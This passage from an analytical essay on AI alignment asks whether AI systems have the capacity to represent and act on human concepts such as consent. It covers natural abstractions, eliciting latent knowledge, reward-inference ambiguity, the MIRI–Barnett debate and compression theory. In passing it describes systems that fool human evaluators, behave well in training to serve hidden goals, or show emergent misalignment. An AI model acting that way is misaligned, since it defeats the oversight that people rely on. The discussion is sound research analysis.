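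The concept may also cover only common cases. Suppose a short rule for "consent" matches people's judgments in 999,999 situations out of a million, and getting the last one right takes another 1,000 bits. A system that is short of capacity and trained for average accuracy will probably use those bits for something else. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that such gaps needn't matter in practice. Image models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause mistakes a person wouldn't make, but the models may still be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike their training data. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to count on smarter-than-human systems turning down opportunities for power if they have strange drives. Unlike an image classifier, a powerful optimiser searches for the cases it handles worst.

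Finally, a system may drop human concepts once it has enough capacity to predict people better another way. This is the most serious objection to Wentworth's mechanism, because he attributes the use of abstractions to limited capacity and claims only that it will continue for the foreseeable future. A human body has more than 10^27 atoms, so simulating one atom by atom is far out of reach. But a system might model people at a level between atoms and human concepts, such as brain circuits, and have no variable for what a person wants.

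Dukakis suggested that a model could lose human concepts during training through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier as it learns something new. The model might learn human concepts early on as a simple approximation, then lose them once it can represent the world in far more detail. He thought this would happen very late, if ever, and that the resulting failures would be fairly obvious. Keeping the concepts also helps a system predict what people say, as long as they go on talking in terms of what they want.

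### What the argument predicts

If predictors already store human concepts, a few examples should be enough to pick one out. Suppose a system represents a million concepts, including the human concept of "consent". Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, so 20 yes-or-no examples would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. Learning a million-bit rule from scratch would take far more. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested a related idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024) and found that human-like representations help AI agents learn human values. Their result supports the step from shared concepts to easy learning, but leaves open whether ordinary training for prediction produces the shared concepts.

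Easy learning is also an imperfect test, because a human simulator, which predicts what the person labelling the examples would say, fits the same examples. Wentworth discusses this problem in *Alignment By Default*, where he hopes for training data good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people collected it. He concedes that such data may not exist. Even assuming a simple representation of human values, he gives training only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of aligning a system this way.

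The argument also implies that a system uses its representation of people's aims to predict their behaviour. If researchers disable that representation, the system's forecasts of human behaviour should get worse while its forecasts of the weather stay about the same. If the forecasts of behaviour don't get worse, the system must be predicting people in some other way. This test is hard to run for values as a whole, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for. Wentworth doubted that researchers would recognise the representation even if they were looking directly at it.

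Under the hypothesis, networks with different designs should converge on the same concepts when they learn from the same world, and may diverge if they learn from sufficiently different worlds. Wentworth guesses that the main cause of convergence is locality, meaning that things directly affect only what is near them in space and time. He expects other universes with this structure to have many familiar abstractions, perhaps even minds. Another participant thought that conservation laws matter too, since a world in which things can vanish without trace leaves distant observers less evidence. A reader of the thread proposed training models only on simulated worlds with many more dimensions than ours, to see whether they develop different abstractions. Progress may be slow, since Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on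 the whole agenda.

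## The case that capacity is not the obstacle

Even if an AI system has enough capacity to represent human concepts, its builders still have to get it to act on the right ones. Training may produce a close imitation of a concept rather than the concept itself. People's behaviour may be consistent with more than one set of goals, leaving it unclear which the system should represent. And a system may represent people's goals accurately without pursuing them.

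Lacking a concept and failing to select it call for different remedies. Suppose a phone's address book lists two people called Sam Lee and a message goes to the wrong one. More storage wouldn't prevent the mistake, but a detail that tells the two apart, such as a street, could. If the right Sam Lee isn't listed, such details won't help until somebody adds him, which requires free space in the address book. Similarly, a system that contains the human concept of consent alongside several imitations needs better evidence about which one people mean, while a system without the concept needs room for it and a reason to learn it.

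### Choosing among near-copies

The alignment researcher Leo Gao argues that a model trained to predict human text will learn how people recognise trees, which is not quite the same as learning which things are trees. People follow some procedure that takes in what they see and returns "tree" or "not tree", and modelling that procedure helps to predict what they will say and do. When a good enough artificial tree fools the procedure, the model does best by predicting the mistake. The human simulator in the diamond example makes the same kind of prediction, while a direct translator would report what the object is.

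Suppose people label 10,000 objects, including ten artificial trees they mistake for real ones, and the system being trained notices finer detail than they do. The rule "is a living tree" fits all but ten of the labels. The rule "looks like a tree to a person" fits every label, so training favours it. A system with very little capacity might treat the ten labels as noise and keep the better rule, but a larger system can fit them all, so in this case extra capacity makes the outcome worse.

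Telling the system in English to use real trees isn't enough, because it still has to interpret "real", a word that people also apply to artificial trees when they are fooled. In a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gave "retargeting the search" as an example of the kind of approach he has hope for. This means finding the part of a system that searches for plans and aiming it at a chosen concept. Gao once had a similar hope for language models. He now thinks that the concept of human values most useful for prediction is the procedure people actually use to judge things, and that a powerful search would find ways to fool that procedure.

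The meaning of "actually a tree" is also unclear. People can improve their judgements, for example by studying biology, so one might define the concept as whatever they would eventually settle on if they kept improving. Gao points out that this process might never settle, or might take an extremely long time. Even if it does settle, the resulting concept is less useful for predicting what people will do tomorrow than their present procedure is. He still sees some hope that the better concept is useful for predicting the world itself, or easy to derive from concepts that are. For instance, knowing whether a tree is living or artificial helps predict whether it will grow and drop its leaves. He also finds it plausible that the fallible human versions of honesty and corrigibility would be good enough for a system that doesn't optimise very hard.

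Near-copies can cause trouble even when nobody is fooled. For example, a surgical robot might have a plan that would turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. A vet's past judgements about healthy dogs would not have distinguished "has working organs" from "can go on living here". No simple rule about shapes separates safe changes from the dangerous one, since rotating the dog is harmless and so is mirroring a diamond. The robot could avoid plans whose results are unclear, but it would have to recognise that a mirrored dog is an unclear case, and that depends on what people value in a dog.

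More capacity does little to solve the selection problem. A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* explained why in terms of description length. Whether training selects the intended goal depends on how complex that goal is, given the system's world model, compared with other goals that would do as well in training. A better world model shortens the description of the intended goal, but it also shortens the descriptions of the others. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits to describe and a competing goal takes 30, and a better world model reduces these to 25 and 15. If each extra bit halves a goal's chance of being selected, training favours the competing goal by about a thousand to one in both cases.

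People who worry about capacity can object that this assumes the right concept is among the candidates. Gao's argument gives some reason to doubt that, because prediction offers little incentive to learn what is actually a tree. If training never required a translation from the system's best model of the world, the system may not have learned one. Gao compares this to a person beside a computer that simulates the world molecule by molecule. The person understands that the questioner wants the truth, but still has to extract it from the simulation. More storage or computation could help with this, but training would then have to pick out the new translation from the others.

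### Whether behaviour fixes a set of goals

Ann drinks tea every morning, although coffee is always available. Her behaviour is consistent with at least three explanations: she prefers tea and chooses what she prefers, which is the most obvious; she prefers coffee and always chooses what she likes less; or she has no preference and drinks tea out of habit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour is ambiguous in this way if nothing is known about how rational the person is.

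They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which determines what the person does in each situation. An observer who knows π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. For Ann, R might give tea a score of 1 and coffee −1, while p picks the action with the higher score. If R gives tea −1 and coffee 1, and p picks the lower score, she still drinks tea, but an assistant that settled on this pair and tried to maximise R would bring her coffee. A planner that ignores the scores and always picks tea works with any R. Every policy has a planner like this, which produces it whatever the scores are, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

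Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations, which would normally rule out such absurd ones, doesn't do so here. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a couple of minus signs to the description. Supposing that people always do exactly what they most want also adds little. If a person's policy takes a million bits to describe, this explanation takes only slightly more, and no other explanation can be much shorter, because each one has to determine the same policy. An explanation that most people would accept also has to specify where to draw the line between values and forgetfulness or false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer than the absurd ones.

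The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the proof that any reward function fits. It measures the length of descriptions in a "reasonable" programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest description, but they would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

Extra capacity doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the result holds even for an observer who can predict the person's actions perfectly. The observer still lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's values or rationality that can't be learned from observation alone. They note that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

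A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing people to thermostats. A thermostat's behaviour fits several different goals. If it breaks, one can say either that it has changed its mind or that it would want somebody to repair it. The commenter thought that attributing concepts and goals to humans also requires interpretation, and that an AI system would need extra assumptions to do it. Without them, the system could still talk to people and predict them, much as people use thermostats without deciding what a thermostat really wants.

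Another participant replied that the comparison fails because having a goal means that some possible situations would satisfy it and others would not. People have goals in this sense, but thermostats don't seem to. A mother who has never thought about floods still wants her child to survive one. Her goals may neither require nor rule out many other outcomes, but they are still real.

Charlie Steiner was not persuaded, and pointed out that it is impossible to fit a unique combination of goals and rationality to human behaviour. The participant objected that such results concern methods that look only at behaviour, while evolution provides a good deal of evidence about what people probably want, and their brains may show how intelligent they are. The participant added that people can have values even if an outside observer cannot infer them. Steiner answered that evolutionary evidence helps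 only if one already knows what evolved creatures tend to want. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly doubt that human biases can be treated as optimal behaviour for an ancestral environment. This would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case".

The reply about the mother seems right for clear cases, and those may be enough to rule out the worst outcomes. But looking inside the brain still requires assumptions, because someone has to decide which processes count as wants and which count as mistakes. The necessary assumptions may be fairly simple. If we assume that people often regret their mistakes and say so, then the fact that Ann never complains about the tea is evidence against the theory that she loves coffee and always chooses wrongly. A language model is trained on many expressions of regret, but without an assumption like this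 one, they are just more behaviour to explain.

Someone worried about capacity could reply that these assumptions are part of the translation and also use capacity. If judgements about irrationality depend on many details of human psychology, translating even a simple value could require all of those details. As with reflective concepts, this is mainly a concern about systems with a poor model of people.

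### Knowing a value and pursuing it

Knowing what someone wants doesn't make one want it too. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gave the example of a neighbour who would be very happy to receive $10,000. The commenter knows this, but the neighbour can't make the commenter want to hand over the money. An AI system might likewise predict how people would rate every outcome without aiming for high ratings. A language model has to represent the values of many different people, whether or not it acts on any of them. Another commenter compared such a model to an actor who can take any role, helpful by default but also able to play a murderous robot if told to. More capacity would increase the range of roles the model could play, but it wouldn't determine which one the model plays.

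Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* asked whether language models' understanding of human values counts against earlier warnings from MIRI. Barnett accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people and had always thought it would be hard to make one care. But he argued that they had also expected trouble with value identification, or producing a function people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Understanding human values is not enough for this, because a system that understands them might lie about them or stay silent.

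Barnett drew on MIRI's earlier writing and talks. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a formal specification could fit human intentions poorly, and that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic fictional depiction of AI. By contrast, GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that builders would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as good as human judgement.

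Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human approval. In his view, getting the full complexity of human values into a system's preferences is a different and much harder task. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if such a machine could work but do not address the main difficulty. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

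MIRI's defenders attribute the gap to how training corrects errors. A system with false beliefs about chemistry makes bad predictions about chemistry, so training can correct the beliefs. A system that doesn't care about people can predict chemistry just as well as one that does. One answer is that trainers can also penalise bad conduct. This works for conduct they can observe and judge, but a system with some other long-term goal might behave well in training because doing so serves that goal.

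Another participant in the thread restated the dispute in terms of description length, saying that human values may be complex but "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short instruction. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. MIRI's side replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger knows nothing about the decision and could not keep up with thousands of questions, but the value of a short instruction still depends on what it refers to. If the model's answers track what people would approve of, a strong optimiser will look for outcomes that win approval without being good, which is the problem Gao describes.

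Some participants in the discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. One of MIRI's defenders was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but worried about whether powerful systems would care robustly, without also caring about other things and without breaking down under much stronger optimisation. The defender would have changed their mind if models had resisted every jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) without separate filters on their inputs or outputs.

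Wentworth tried to explain MIRI's position with a toy system that runs on a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can simulate the physics of the universe from exponentially many starting points. Capacity does not constrain this system, but he thought the hardest part to explain was how to point it at human values. He estimated that MIRI's researchers would have recognised this account of their views as readily in 2016 as in 2023.

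A year after publishing *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett stood by its content but regretted wording it carelessly. He restated his main point as one about behaviour. Many people in AI safety around 2015 had worried that a general AI would follow a slightly wrong goal to the letter, whereas language models usually act on what their users mean. A later reviewer wrote that the original discussion "essentially failed to make progress". Another thought Barnett had noticed a real change of mind. This reviewer said that people in the field believed in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that by then it would be too late to help. Language models, the reviewer said, then did so approximately without killing anyone. The same reviewer found it implausible for Yudkowsky to deny, in his 2024 preface, that *The Hidden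 Complexity of Wishes* had been a parable about AI.

Barnett's evidence bears on capacity even if MIRI's replies are correct. GPT-4 could not have predicted moral judgements in ordinary cases without room for something that functions like the concepts involved. However, matching an average person's answers in text falls well short of a translation that stays faithful under optimisation. Such a translation might be far longer, and GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions cannot rule this out. Length also matters in Yudkowsky's argument, because the more that training has to put into a system's preferences, the more it can get wrong. If those preferences can refer to a concept that the system already stores, training has much less to add, but it still has to establish that reference and keep it in place as the system learns.

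## How long a translation from human concepts can be

The length of a description depends on the language it uses. A chess player can say "castling" where anyone else would need a paragraph to describe the move. In Wentworth's worst case, an AI system's internal language is so unlike human thought that the description of a human concept is too long for the system to hold. The invariance theorem, a basic result of algorithmic information theory, limits how much the choice of language can change the length of a description, but the limit may be too high to guarantee that the description fits in a particular system.

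### The cost of an interpreter

Suppose that something has a short description in a language V, and somebody wants to describe it in a language U. Both languages are universal, meaning that each can express any computation. One option is to write an interpreter for V in U and attach the original description to it. The shortest description in U can't be longer than this combination, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

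where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x in the two languages, and c is the length of the interpreter. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to file compression. A general-purpose programming language never does worse than a specialised code by more than the length of the program that decodes it.

The interpreter's length is a constant because it is the same for every x, but it can still be enormous. It becomes negligible when the files being compressed are large enough, but it still counts against a system's fixed capacity. If the system can store at most 30 billion bits and an interpreter for human concepts takes 50 billion, the interpreter doesn't fit, however short the concepts' descriptions are in human terms.

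A system needs only one interpreter for all its concepts. Suppose it has to represent 10,000 concepts of 300 bits each, using an interpreter of 100 million bits. The total is 103 million bits, or 10,300 bits per concept. Some concepts won't need the interpreter at all. "Circle" probably has a short rule in almost any language, though "appealing" probably doesn't.

An interpreter for "appealing" would take a situation and return a person's judgement of it, so at worst it would be a model of a whole human mind. *The AI is the model* gives a reason to expect even simple wishes to draw on much of that model. To represent that Charlie wants to go to the gym, an AI system needs a description of Charlie as someone who wants things, and of "go" and "gym" as Charlie understands them. The essay rejects writing out human values separately, as a score for every possible history of the world, because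 the result would be impractically large. Just 100 yes-or-no events allow more than 10^30 histories. A compressed version would be usable, but the essay concludes that it would be more or less the entire AI.

How much the interpreter adds depends on what the system already contains. *Condensation* illustrates this with the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress Wikipedia. A decompression program that contains all of Wikipedia can reproduce it from an empty file, so a fair comparison has to count the program as well as the file. Similarly, translations of reflective concepts such as "appealing" are short only in a system that already has a good model of people.

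### Short translations that take too long

The invariance theorem ignores running time. With unlimited computing power, a very short program might work out human values, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both human brains and everything people learn from. The program would simulate those laws until people appeared, which would take more computing power than anyone could have.

Demski proposed a measure that counts both length and time. He was responding to Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report on eliciting latent knowledge, which allows for a direct translator that needs arbitrarily large amounts of computation. Demski argued that if there is no limit on computation, no training process can be relied on to find the translator, so a solution has to include some reason to expect a limit.

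In his definition, a program reads the full record of the predictor's computation and returns two bits. One bit indicates whether the program can answer a particular question in this situation, and the other gives the answer. If the program has length K and runs for T steps, its score is K + log₂ T. For example, a program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9. The predictor has "L-knowledge" of the answer if some program with a score of at most L gives it. The program's answer must be correct whenever the first bit indicates that it can answer. Otherwise, a program that always answers "yes" would count as knowledge whenever the answer happened to be yes.

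Demski wanted to exclude information that a system has but can't use, such as the contents of an encrypted book. This is hard to do with a score that counts only the logarithm of running time. A short program that tries every possible 256-bit key needs up to 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make, but they add only 256 to its score. A program of 10,000 bits that finishes in 1,024 steps gets a higher score, 10,010, although it is the only one of the two that could be run in practice. A translation with a low score may therefore be unusable.

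The definition also requires that a translation never be wrong when it gives a definite answer, so one that is right 95 per cent of the time doesn't count. But the definition allows a program that recognises just one situation and prints a memorised answer, so above some value of L every fact counts as known. Demski thinks this is fine for safety, where the worry is a reporter that leaves out something the predictor knows.

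He also conjectured that if a system's plans importantly rely on a fact, the system has L-knowledge of it for some fairly low L. For example, a burglar who plans a break-in around the time of the guard's tea break must have that time available while planning. If the conjecture is true, any fact that an AI system could exploit against people has a fairly short translation. Nobody has proved it, and even a short translation may be hard to find.

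### Christiano's bound

Christiano replied that the direct translator's complexity can grow without limit and still be small relative to the predictor's. If translation always takes 0.1 per cent of the predictor's computation, the amount grows without limit as predictors grow, but anyone who can run the predictor needs only 0.1 per cent more computation to run the translator too. He saw some hope of showing that the translator need be no more complex than the part of the predictor that affects its predictions, plus a term that depends only on the complexity of the human's model of the world. At worst, the translator could repeat the predictor's computation and restate the results in human terms.

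This bound assumes that a predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact, and does so to improve its predictions. Christiano accepts that this definition of knowledge is incomplete. A later critic objected that the bound then covers only what the predictor explicitly represents. The predictor might represent where a diamond is and where the walls of its vault are, but not whether the diamond is inside the vault. Working that out is easy, but such calculations can be arbitrarily hard. A predictor that represents the position of every piece on a chessboard has all the information needed to answer "Can White force a win?", but working out the answer might take more computation than everything else the predictor does.

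The definition may also exclude the facts that matter most. Once the predictor has inferred that a screen will block the camera, nothing behind the screen affects what the camera will show. By Christiano's definition, the predictor then doesn't count as knowing what happens there, even if it represents the theft in detail.

The critic's partial remedy is to split a question into smaller ones until the predictor represents the answer to each, then add up the length of the steps that combine those answers. This limits the length of the translation for any finite list of questions that people know how to split, but not for every question anyone could ask. That may be enough for human concepts. A system that has to respect consent needs a translation of "consent" and the concepts it depends on, but it doesn't need an answer to every question in English.

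Even a proof of Christiano's bound wouldn't show that the translation fits. If the predictor fills the system, there is no room for a translator of the same size. The translator fits only if it can reuse the predictor's results instead of recomputing them, so that the human term accounts for most of the added size. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a predictor whose results are hard to find. It keeps a list of claims in an internal language, and where it stores a given fact depends on which other facts it has recorded and in what order. A translator that always reads the same few activations would fail, so the translator would have to search the list. The search program might be short, but it would take time to run on every question.

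### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent Bob uses. It requires no measure of the predictor's complexity. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. It also assumes mediation, which means that each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so anyone who knows either latent learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁.

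Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent. If each observation alone determines Alice's latent, then her latent is part of what the observations share, and Bob's latent must carry everything they share. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's latent is sure to be a function of his only if each observation alone determines it.

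The theorem also covers approximate cases. For example, someone might flip a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Bob's latent is the exact bias, and Alice's is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always favours the same side, so it leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

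Those 0.12 bits measure the uncertainty left after translation, and the translation rule itself could take far more bits to write down. Suppose Alice's latent has a million possible values. She numbers them in order, and Bob numbers them at random. Bob's number determines Alice's exactly, so no uncertainty is left, but a table that converts his numbering into hers takes about 18 million bits.

Because of redundancy, Bob may not need the table. If his model can generate examples of what he expects to observe, he can generate one that matches his own number and use Alice's rule to read her latent off it. In the coin example, he imagines 1,000 flips and counts the heads. Given Bob's model, the translation therefore needs to be only slightly longer than Alice's rule, however alien his ontology is. For "tree", that rule is roughly the part of human vision that recognises trees. The rule may be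 long, and generating examples may be slow.

The theorem applies only to natural latents, which don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell don't prove that "tree" or "consent" is one. It also assumes that the agents agree about observations, so it doesn't cover circumstances in which they disagree. If an optimiser fills a park with wooden posts and a few leaves, Alice's rule may still return "tree". The theorem can therefore support a faithful translation without showing that the translation is robust.

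### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with a whole system of concepts at once. *Condensation* explains it with the example of an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has a label listing the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks several questions together, and the clerk fetches every notebook whose label lists any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

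Suppose fluid mechanics takes 50 pages, population dynamics takes 40, and both also need the same 30 pages about differential equations. If each subject's notebook has its own copy of those 30 pages, a visitor who asks about both subjects needs 80 + 70 = 150 pages. If the shared pages have their own notebook, that visitor needs only 120, and a visitor who asks about one subject needs the same number as before. Minimising the text in this way puts a general idea in its own notebook.

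A condensation is perfect if, for every combination of questions, the text fetched contains no more information than the answers. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions agree. The contents of a notebook and all the more general notebooks above it determine the contents of the corresponding group in the other condensation, and vice versa. He also proved a version for nearly perfect condensations. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one notebook holds everything the questions share.

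The summary also uses an example of 36 points scattered around four centres to describe when a good condensation is possible. A model that stores the centres separately has to retrieve much less information to answer a question about the last point than one that predicts each point from all the earlier ones. This works because a single point is enough to locate its centre fairly accurately. A concept that people can identify only after hundreds of varied examples would not condense so well.

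The theory leaves out much of what matters for capacity. *Condensation* counts only the text that a clerk fetches, not the storage or the work of turning the text into an answer. Some collections of questions have no perfect or even approximate condensation. *Condensation and relevance* adds that the agents must already agree on the questions, or "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments. If a system has no reason to predict what people find appealing, the theorem does not imply that it will have a notebook that helps with that question.

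It is also unclear how many real concepts the theorem covers. *Research directions in condensation* illustrates nearly perfect condensation with dice and calls for less artificial examples. A tree and its branches are a harder case because some evidence about the tree's shape is also evidence about a particular branch, so two good descriptions may divide the picture differently. In a similar case involving random walks, the essay predicts that each concept in one description will depend on a few concepts in the other. A translation would then have few inputs, but the rule for combining them could still be long.

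An algorithmic version of the theory measures program length instead of uncertainty, so an agreement theorem for it would directly limit the length of a translation. But this version handles small pieces of information badly. A random string of 1,000 bits, 70 per cent of them ones, compresses to about 881 bits. If each bit has its own notebook, the saving disappears, because no notebook can be shorter than one bit. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* mentions a possible solution by Eisenstat but calls it "maybe unfinished, unpublished".

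### A budget in bits

None of these results gives the length of an actual human concept, but rough estimates can show which translations are likely to fit. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would store about 28.8 billion bits, and one with a trillion parameters would store 3.6 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

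*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much information an average English-speaking adult has learned about the language. It adds up separate estimates for sounds, the forms of words, their meanings, their frequencies and syntax, and reaches 12.5 million bits. This is about 1.56 megabytes, or 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. Most of it is word meanings, and very little is syntax, even in the paper's highest estimates.

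A model with 8 billion parameters could store this 2,300 times over, or about 500 times at the 0.8 bits per parameter given in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. Word meanings would still fit easily even if the estimate were a hundred times too low. Facts take up far more room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

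However, 12.5 million bits is what someone who already has a human brain must learn about a language. For a person who knows 40,000 words, that is at most about 310 bits per word. This may be enough for a child who can see colours to place "crimson" among them, but a system with no concept of colour would need much more. In the notation of the invariance theorem, the estimate is closer to K_V, the length of the concepts in human terms, than to K_V + c.

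The information in a whole brain sets a rough upper limit on the length of the interpreter, since a simulated person could answer questions about their own concepts. Most of what a brain learns is probably in its synapses, the connections between neurons. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues studied how much a single synapse could store, using tissue from a rat's hippocampus, in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015). They looked for places where one nerve fibre makes two or more contacts with the same branch of another neuron. These contacts have had the same history of activity, so any difference in size between them indicates how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The smaller the difference, the more distinct strengths a synapse can reliably have, and the more bits it can store.

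A synapse with two distinguishable strengths stores one bit, and one with 32 stores five. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, which gives 100 trillion bits at one bit per synapse and 500 trillion at five. A complete wiring diagram would be larger still. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates the storage needed to describe every synapse, and its simplest descriptions record only what each synapse connects. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the two neurons that each synapse joins would take about 7,400 trillion bits.

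Some estimates are much lower. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* cites Wolff's calculations, based on the number of neurons, that a brain has between 1,000 and 10,000 megabytes of raw storage. As a check, it suggests that an average person knows about as much as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains, which fits on two CDs when compressed.

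| Quantity | Bits | Compared with 8 billion parameters | Compared with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult's knowledge of English | 12.5 million | 0.04% of capacity | 0.0003% of capacity |
| Brain, estimated from neurons | 8 to 80 billion | 0.3 to 2.8 times capacity | 0.2% to 2% of capacity |
| Brain, one bit per synapse | 100 trillion | 3,500 times capacity | 28 times capacity |
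| Brain, five bits per synapse | 500 trillion | 17,000 times capacity | 140 times capacity |
| Plain list of the brain's connections | 7,400 trillion | 260,000 times capacity | 2,100 times capacity |

A whole brain doesn't fit in a model with a trillion parameters according to the estimates based on synapses, but it fits easily according to the estimate based on neurons. The brain figures differ by a factor of nearly a million, partly because they measure different things. Counting the possible states of a synapse gives the most information that an ideal observer could read from it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes this from what a network of synapses can store and safely retrieve by biologically plausible means. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is closer to the second kind, because it depends on what a trained model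 has memorised.

Much of what a brain stores also has nothing to do with the concepts an AI system would need. A translation of "consent" doesn't have to include how to ride a bicycle or what a primary school teacher looked like. On the other hand, recording the strength of every synapse wouldn't be enough to simulate a person, because the simulation would also need the wiring and the rules by which neurons operate. The brain figures are therefore poor estimates of the interpreter's length, but they do show that copying a person's entire brain may take too much capacity. A system that starts with no model of people would therefore need a more compact model than a full copy.

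### Whether human values pass through a bottleneck

The values in that model might be much smaller than the rest of it if evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels, as the bottleneck argument holds. The contradictions in human values would then be a side effect of those narrow channels, like the smudges that heavy compression adds to a photograph.

The argument draws support from a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning someone's goals from demonstrations of their behaviour. The number of demonstrations rises slightly faster than the number of dimensions in which the goals can vary. The argument's estimate for 1,000 dimensions is at least 20 billion demonstrations, which a narrow bottleneck reduces by a factor of about 200, to 100 million. However, the formula only shows how many demonstrations are enough, so a better method might need fewer.

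The author also proposes testing this by asking people to compare pairs of options and measuring how well their answers predict further choices. If values have about ten dimensions, improvement in the predictions should slow sharply after about 150 comparisons. If the predictions keep improving well beyond that, values probably have many more dimensions.

A supporter of the argument pointed to emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained to write bad code also begins to give false medical advice and praise Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's activations often control this behaviour, which might suggest that the model's concept of goodness is small. But a direction is useful only with the rest of the model to interpret it, so it does not describe goodness by itself. One critic noted that a model may have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants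 to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. Similarly, an empty file can encode Wikipedia only if the program that decodes it is large enough to produce the whole text.

The supporter accepted this and suggested a looser limit. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 64 billion bits. It contains a decent approximation of goodness along with much else, so the approximation must be smaller than 64 billion bits. Researchers could tighten the limit by measuring what fraction of the weights represents goodness, but nobody in the discussion knew how to do this. The limit also applies only to the approximation, which may fail in unfamiliar cases.

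The critic also objected that a simple source of motivation doesn't imply simple values. A person's values depend on experience too, and a lifetime of it takes a great many bits to describe. Two children born with the same desire for approval may grow up to be a monk and a comedian. A short list of drives therefore doesn't usefully limit how long a description of the resulting values could be. The critic doubted that human values are particularly simple, but thought they were small enough to leave a human brain with spare capacity.

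## How many concepts a network can hold

The estimates in bits measure how much a network's weights can store. But when the network processes an input, each layer represents concepts using only its own activations, often a few thousand numbers. Superposition lets a layer represent more concepts than it has activations. How many more depends on how many concepts are active at once and how the rest of the network extracts them.

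### Two concepts in one number

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which a layer has a single activation to represent two features of a text, such as "mentions a dog" (f₁) and "mentions a violin" (f₂). Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The layer stores h = f₁ − f₂, so h is 1 if the text mentions only a dog, −1 if it mentions only a violin, and 0 if it mentions neither or both.

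A decoder is any rule that reads the features back from the activations. One decoder uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReLU(h) gives the dog feature and ReLU(−h) gives the violin feature. Both readings are correct unless the text mentions both a dog and a violin, in which case both readings are zero. If p is 1 per cent, that happens in one text in 10,000. The decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99 per cent here and approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

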